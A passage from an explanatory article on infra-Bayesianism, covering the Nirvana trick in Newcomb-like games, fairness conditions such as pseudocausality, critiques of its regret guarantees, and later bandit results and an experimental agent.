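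Nirvana's infinite value matters more. If Nirvana were worth a finite amount N, Murphy's most damaging false prediction against (2,1) would still be (2,2), which would give the agent $1 with probability 0.99 and N with probability 0.01. For (2,1) to keep its full value of 99.01, N must satisfy 0.99 + 0.01N ≥ 99.01, so N must be at least 9,802. In general, N must be at least 99/ε − 98, which grows without limit as Omega's error rate ε approaches zero.

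With a smaller N, the agent can still choose correctly while badly undervaluing its choice. At N = 1,000, it chooses (2,1) but values it at only 10.99. At N = 101, which is the most anyone can win in the game, (2,1) and (2,2) tie at 2. Diffractor and Vanessa face the same trade-off in the full theory. Infinite reward can capture any problem of this kind but makes the mathematics ugly. Their alternative, a reward of 1 (the maximum) forever afterward, is more elegant and closer to learning theory but captures fewer problems.

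### Does the trick only return what went in?

In 2023 a commenter cited Larsen's transparent example against the whole approach. The commenter asked why a modeller who assigns infinite utility to certain cases, just so that Murphy will ignore them, shouldn't cross them out by hand. On this view, the transparent game shows that, in general, the trick gives back whatever the modeller put in, and that the infinite utilities only make this look like a decision.

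The tables support much of this. In Newcomb's problem, crossing out the infinite entries leaves one number in each row, so Murphy has no choice. Larsen told another commenter that he wants the agent to reason only over the diagonal, where the prediction matches the policy. In the transparent game, the diagonal entries are 100, 0, 100 and 1, which give the right answer without any noise. The trick of using infinite entries imitates crossing out everything off the diagonal, but does worse in this game.

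Pessimism isn't essential to one-boxing either. In another discussion, Kosoy agreed that an optimist would also one-box if a false prediction gave utility of minus infinity instead of plus infinity. Such an agent also gets the transparent game right, because its best cases are the true payoffs. But it fails in Gelb's mirror-image game, where it values the policy (2,2) at 101 although it earns only 1.

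Replying to the 2023 commenter, Kosoy first said that the theory can do without Nirvana. In a more general version, the model stops when an action contradicts the prediction. Gelb works this out using hypotheses whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent there minimises expected loss, and missing probability adds no loss, so Murphy still avoids contradictions. In a later note on their introduction, one of its authors wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics in its most elegant form. The more general version removes the infinities, but the modeller still has to specify which actions contradict which predictions.

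Kosoy, however, considered this a detail. She thinks Newcomb-like puzzles matter because they show where classical theories of agency go wrong, but that evidential and causal decision theory are too "toyish" to be the theories to test. Both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in exactly the form the theory needs. She would instead test an agent that has to learn while playing such a game repeatedly. Classical reinforcement learners learn to one-box in the original Newcomb's problem, Kosoy said, but in Newcomb-like games in general they fail to converge to the best reward. Bell and colleagues had proved a related limit in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Agents that learn by estimating the value of actions can only converge to a policy whose every action is optimal given that the agent has that policy, and the best policy may not meet this condition.

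An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward if the game is pseudocausal. Kosoy called this a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm. Algorithms with reasonably good guarantees existed for simpler problems, but nobody had yet proposed one for the class of models that counterfactual mugging needs. An agent could also try policies blindly until one worked well, but she thought the goal was to exploit regularities in the world, which blind search doesn't do.

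In a single round of Gelb's noisy transparent game, (2,1) and (2,2) tie, just as they do above when N = 101, because a contradiction counts as no better than leaving with both prizes. Repeating the game breaks the tie. If Murphy keeps predicting (2,2) against an agent that plays (2,1), each game brings another chance of a contradiction, and the expected loss per game after n games is about 0.999 × (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.01, that is 0.99 after one game, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. Murphy eventually does better by matching the agent's policy in most games, so (2,1) comes out ahead. Gelb also states a theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, policies optimal in the infra-Bayesian model are also optimal in the original problem, in the limit where the agent values future games as much as present ones.

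### Which games are fair?

The remaining case is the transparent game without noise, where Kosoy leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed. "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless", she wrote. To succeed, an agent would have to follow its plan even after seeing something its hypothesis rules out. But a learner that sees this discards the hypothesis and acts on the ones it has left.

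For any decision theory, someone can invent a game that rewards everyone except the theory's followers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an earlier theory that recommends one-boxing, gave the example of games that favour agents who choose options in alphabetical order. Decision theorists therefore need a fairness condition to determine which games count. Larsen presents pseudocausality as infra-Bayesianism's version, and Kosoy argued that any such condition should include it, since without it an agent is not guaranteed to be able to learn. In games that violate it, she would give up reflective consistency, which roughly means that an agent does not want to change how it decides. The commenter still expected a learning agent to solve such problems, but Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem was "lurking there".

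There is some danger of choosing the condition to fit the theory. The transparent game doesn't punish anyone for using a particular decision procedure, since Omega cares only about what the agent would do with a full box. Kosoy's reason for excluding the game is at least independent of the example, but she soon had to qualify it after her spouse pointed out that she had misdescribed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory in which the agent has hypotheses about the whole physical world, including itself. Such an agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of the noiseless transparent game.

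A physicalist agent would still differ from an updateless one in more complicated games. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent might two-box, because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable. In another example, Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do after seeing a green light, but the light is always red. The physicalist agent might also two-box in this game, because an agent that remembered seeing green would revise all its assumptions about the world. Kosoy concluded that there was room for a fairness condition weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one updateless decision theory would need.

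### Is the world in these examples too big to model?

Larsen, like Kosoy, counts Newcomb's problem as non-realizable because the player cannot simulate Omega. But the player doesn't need to, since the post lists every possible prediction in advance, each environment can be described in a sentence, and one of them is true. Gelb observes that the infra-Bayesian model of the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. A plain Bayesian could include that environment among its hypotheses, which also explains why a classical learner can handle the problem. When Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on the problem, they too gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

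Counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and the transparent game are harder because their outcomes depend on what the agent would do after an observation it may never make. No environment that responds only to actual actions can reproduce this. Using a set of environments helps because Murphy's choice among them can depend on the agent's whole policy. Still, a classical agent fails because its hypotheses are of the wrong type, not because the world is too complicated. A Bayesian whose hypotheses described an outcome for every policy could represent each game with a single hypothesis.

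Larsen's examples therefore don't connect realizability with decision theory, the two subjects in his title. An example that did would need both a predictor and something the agent cannot model. For instance, box A might hold anything from $1 to $150, depending on a process too complicated for the agent to describe. One-boxing would still guarantee $100 and two-boxing only $1, so the maximin agent would one-box without needing any probabilities for box A. A Bayesian would need those probabilities, and it would two-box if its prior put the average amount in box A above $100.

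## How was the post received, and how do its claims stand now?

Larsen's post found a small audience. By May 2026 it had 42 points from reader votes on LessWrong, according to the list of linking posts under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction. Shimi's guide had 61. *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the first technical post of the original series, had 41, about the same as Larsen's gentler explanation.

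The comment thread is short. One reader, who had been interested in the project but hadn't got past the mathematics, wrote that infra-distributions now felt "really intuitive", a little like probabilities that are intervals. Another was still "quite confused" about the decision rule, and asked whether the set contains every distribution that fits the observations and whether the agent gives more weight to those that fit best. Larsen replied that the reader had not missed anything obvious. He said the full framework is "genuinely very complicated" and he had only wanted to motivate the basic ideas.

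The objection about quines was more critical, as was a commenter's question about why one shouldn't keep Bayesian beliefs and switch to updateless decision theory, if causal decision theory is what fails in Newcomb's problem. The reply was that realizability is the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism. If so, the guarantees the theory can give an agent that cannot model its world matter most.

Larsen wrote that he was working on further posts and planned to cover LF-duality in one of them. None seems to have appeared. The list of posts that link to this one includes no others by him, which fits his remark that he would have kept studying infra-Bayesianism if he had not joined MATS.

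### Other introductions

Filan's interview with Kosoy covered Larsen's two subjects in March 2021. Shimi's guide, from two months earlier, takes more work to read. He recommends spending between two hours and a whole afternoon on a detailed reading, and says he had to go back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the original.

Shimi explains much that Larsen leaves out, including a-measures and the reason for updating them as the theory does. He illustrates that reason with Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue the traveller only if the traveller would pay after reaching the city. Someone who makes the best choice at each step wouldn't pay, and so never gets the lift. Shimi also introduces belief functions, which take a policy and return a set of a-measures over the histories it could lead to. He simplifies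 the mathematics by assuming finitely many histories. An a-measure is then a list of numbers, one for each history and one for the constant, and ordinary geometry replaces functional analysis.

David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) contains no mathematics. He wrote it during a contest to explain the theory in the language of game theory. The prize was $500, and other people added $980. No entry did exactly what the organiser had asked, but Matolcsi received 75% of the money, or $1,110. The organiser called his post the best conceptual explanation so far, but said it mainly lacked links between the concepts and the mathematics. Larsen's post provides some of those links by giving formulas for the set and the decision rule.

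Lorxus's *Untangling Infrabayesianism* is a redistillation for people who do want the mathematics. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) is a series, so it can build up slowly. It introduces ordinary reinforcement learning and explains what goes wrong with Bayesian agents before moving on to credal sets, learnability and Newcomb-like games. Her post on credal sets had 42 points, the same as Larsen's. A note in Diffractor and Vanessa's own introduction now recommends Gelb's series to newcomers, because the original series "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy", although some of the original's results appear nowhere else.

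### "Pretty weak" guarantees

Matolcsi also examined the theory's main promise in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). He concluded that the guarantees anyone could then prove for general environments were "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brought better ones closer.

In classical theory, an agent learns a hypothesis class if its average regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as it cares about a longer and longer future. This definition doesn't cover environments outside the class. Suppose an agent considers only environments where each observation depends only on its latest action, and one of its two actions is always worse. The agent plays the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently the first time they don't. If the observations are fair coin tosses,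 it wastes two rounds on average, so it still counts as having learned the class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, it never switches to the better action.

A larger class of environments still has this problem, but with a more complicated pattern. In Matolcsi's next example, the observation is 1 in rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 in the rest. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence, so it may cause an agent limited to such environments to fail.

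Infra-Bayesianism helps here because a hypothesis can describe only part of the sequence. One such hypothesis is that the observation is 0 in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9, with no constraint on the other rounds. Suppose that the agent incurs a loss of 3 when it observes a 1, and an additional loss of 1 when it plays the worse action. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, and two thirds are divisible by neither 4 nor 9.

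| What the hypothesis allows Murphy | Loss per round if Murphy gives as many 1s as possible | Loss per round if Murphy triggers the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.00 | 1.82 + 1 = 2.82 |
| Only 0s in rounds divisible by 4 or 9 | 2.00 | 1.82 + 1 = 2.82 |

If Murphy can do anything, triggering the failure isn't worth the 1s he would have to give up. The failure therefore doesn't worsen the agent's worst case, and an agent with low regret may still have it. Under the second hypothesis, the failure raises the worst-case loss from 2.00 to 2.82 per round, so no agent with low regret can have it. The agent needs a hypothesis that explains most, but not all, of the good things that happen.

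Without one, the agent may fail to act even on a lesson it has already learned. Matolcsi imagines an agent that knows a hot stove always burns its hand and expects everything it can't explain to go badly. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. A Murphy with control over the weather would have kept it raining, so this history is not part of the worst case under any of the agent's hypotheses. The agent's next actions therefore don't affect its regret, and it might "celebrate by touching the hot stove".

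Kosoy replied that an agent would touch the stove only to explore, which it must do to learn. She added that people who played with chemicals may also have looked foolish before chemistry produced fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it was odd for a change in the weather to cancel the guarantee. Kosoy then agreed that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but said that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to. She proposed a stricter requirement but soon withdrew it, because two hypotheses can be true of the same world even when no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be sure that touching it won't help.

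So Matolcsi was right about what the theorems imply, even if no sensible algorithm would behave like his agent. He also considered adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from unexplained events. But if the average covers a fixed number of rounds, a world where good and bad luck come in longer and longer runs, like Gelb's doubling coin, eventually contradicts every such hypothesis. If it covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which the definition of learning does not allow.

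Matolcsi cites a result that weakens the case for infra-Bayesianism in an example very like Larsen's. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction learns that every second bit is fixed, even if no computer could produce the other bits. It therefore succeeds without having the true environment among its hypotheses. Matolcsi complained that such a simple fact shouldn't need a hard theorem. The result also doesn't help a real agent, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction.

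### How fast can such an agent learn?

Later work has put numbers on the guarantees, mostly for bandit problems. In these, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and its choice does not affect which options it has later. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis, gave each arm a credal set. In every round the agent picks an arm, Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent doesn't know the sets at the start. Its regret after T rounds is

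regret = T × V* − expected total reward

V* is the highest reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it already knew the sets. Over T rounds, Kosoy's algorithm keeps total regret to roughly √T times a factor that depends on the problem. Ignoring that factor, the bound on average regret per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

One of her examples is a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips but switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The system can learn the total and treat the split as Murphy's choice. An ordinary bandit algorithm would need the split to come from a fixed distribution. Algorithms for fully adversarial bandits need either a limited number of arms or a reward that changes smoothly with the settings. The reward might not change smoothly here, because drivers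 might abruptly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer.

Kosoy accepts a weaker standard of success in exchange. If everybody goes to the beach all year, the system only has to do as well as the lights that are best for the worst split, not lights tuned for beach traffic. Appel and Kosoy (2025) noted in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this standard is less pessimistic than it sounds. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. So if the hypothesis class also includes "everybody goes to the beach", and that is true, the system has to do about as well as lights tuned for beach traffic.

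Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to a much wider range of repeated decisions. Their agent makes forecasts with a kind of prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the forecasts must come to agree with the hypothesis. Another bettor profits whenever the market expects too much reward, which keeps the agent from becoming too optimistic.

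For linear bandits, their bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, while Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. For agents that move between a finite number of states, they improved the bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is now the number of episodes. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming the same limit on rewards in both cases, it is smaller only when T exceeds the number of actions times the seventh power of the number of states, which is 20 million episodes for 2 actions and 10 states.

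Neither work offers an algorithm known to run in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for a special case, in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations connect each arm to its possible average outcomes. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arms and outcomes it considers possible, and picks the arm whose worst-case reward within the ellipsoid is highest. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. If the average outcome stays inside, the arm is doing about as well as the agent expected.

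Kosoy and Pathak proved a T^(2/3) bound for this method mostly by themselves. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, then improved the bound to √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In the improved version, the agent stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against its ellipsoid is strong enough.

They also showed that this case can't be extended far. If the outcomes fill a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard. Even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm, unless P = NP. In another case, planning is easy but learning is still hard. These results matter for Larsen's argument from computation because, even with sets in place of exact models, finding the choice with the best worst case can take more computing power than the agent has.

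### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built their agent for problems small enough to avoid this difficulty. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many a-measures, but only those at its corners can affect a worst case, so the agent stores only those. At each step, it computes the worst case of each candidate policy in a list, follows the policy with the best worst case, and updates the a-measures on what it sees. With only one a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary bandit problems, as it should.

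Their environment with Knightian uncertainty has two arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses new probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it averages 0.3 less per step than the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better averages 0.5 less per step at worst, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

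This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent because the classical agents had priors that put all their probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. They argue that a Bayesian has to choose some prior, and the intervals don't determine which one.

A second experiment is more informative, because the agents can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

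| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, a Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, and one with a badly wrong prior did far worse. Adding random exploration reduced the badly informed Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the well-informed Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm had the higher reward and avoided it because any trap would be on that arm.

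In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent had nothing to learn in this problem. It switched to one-boxing at that threshold and earned the best possible reward at every level of accuracy tested. It also chose optimally in other games with predictors, some of which require it to randomise.

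The agent handles only stateless problems, where its actions don't change the situation it faces next, with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of steps. This differs from the √T results partly because Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, while Kosoy measures it against the best guarantee. In the first experiment, the best guarantee, V*, is 0.4 and the agent never averages less than that, so it has no regret by Kosoy's definition.
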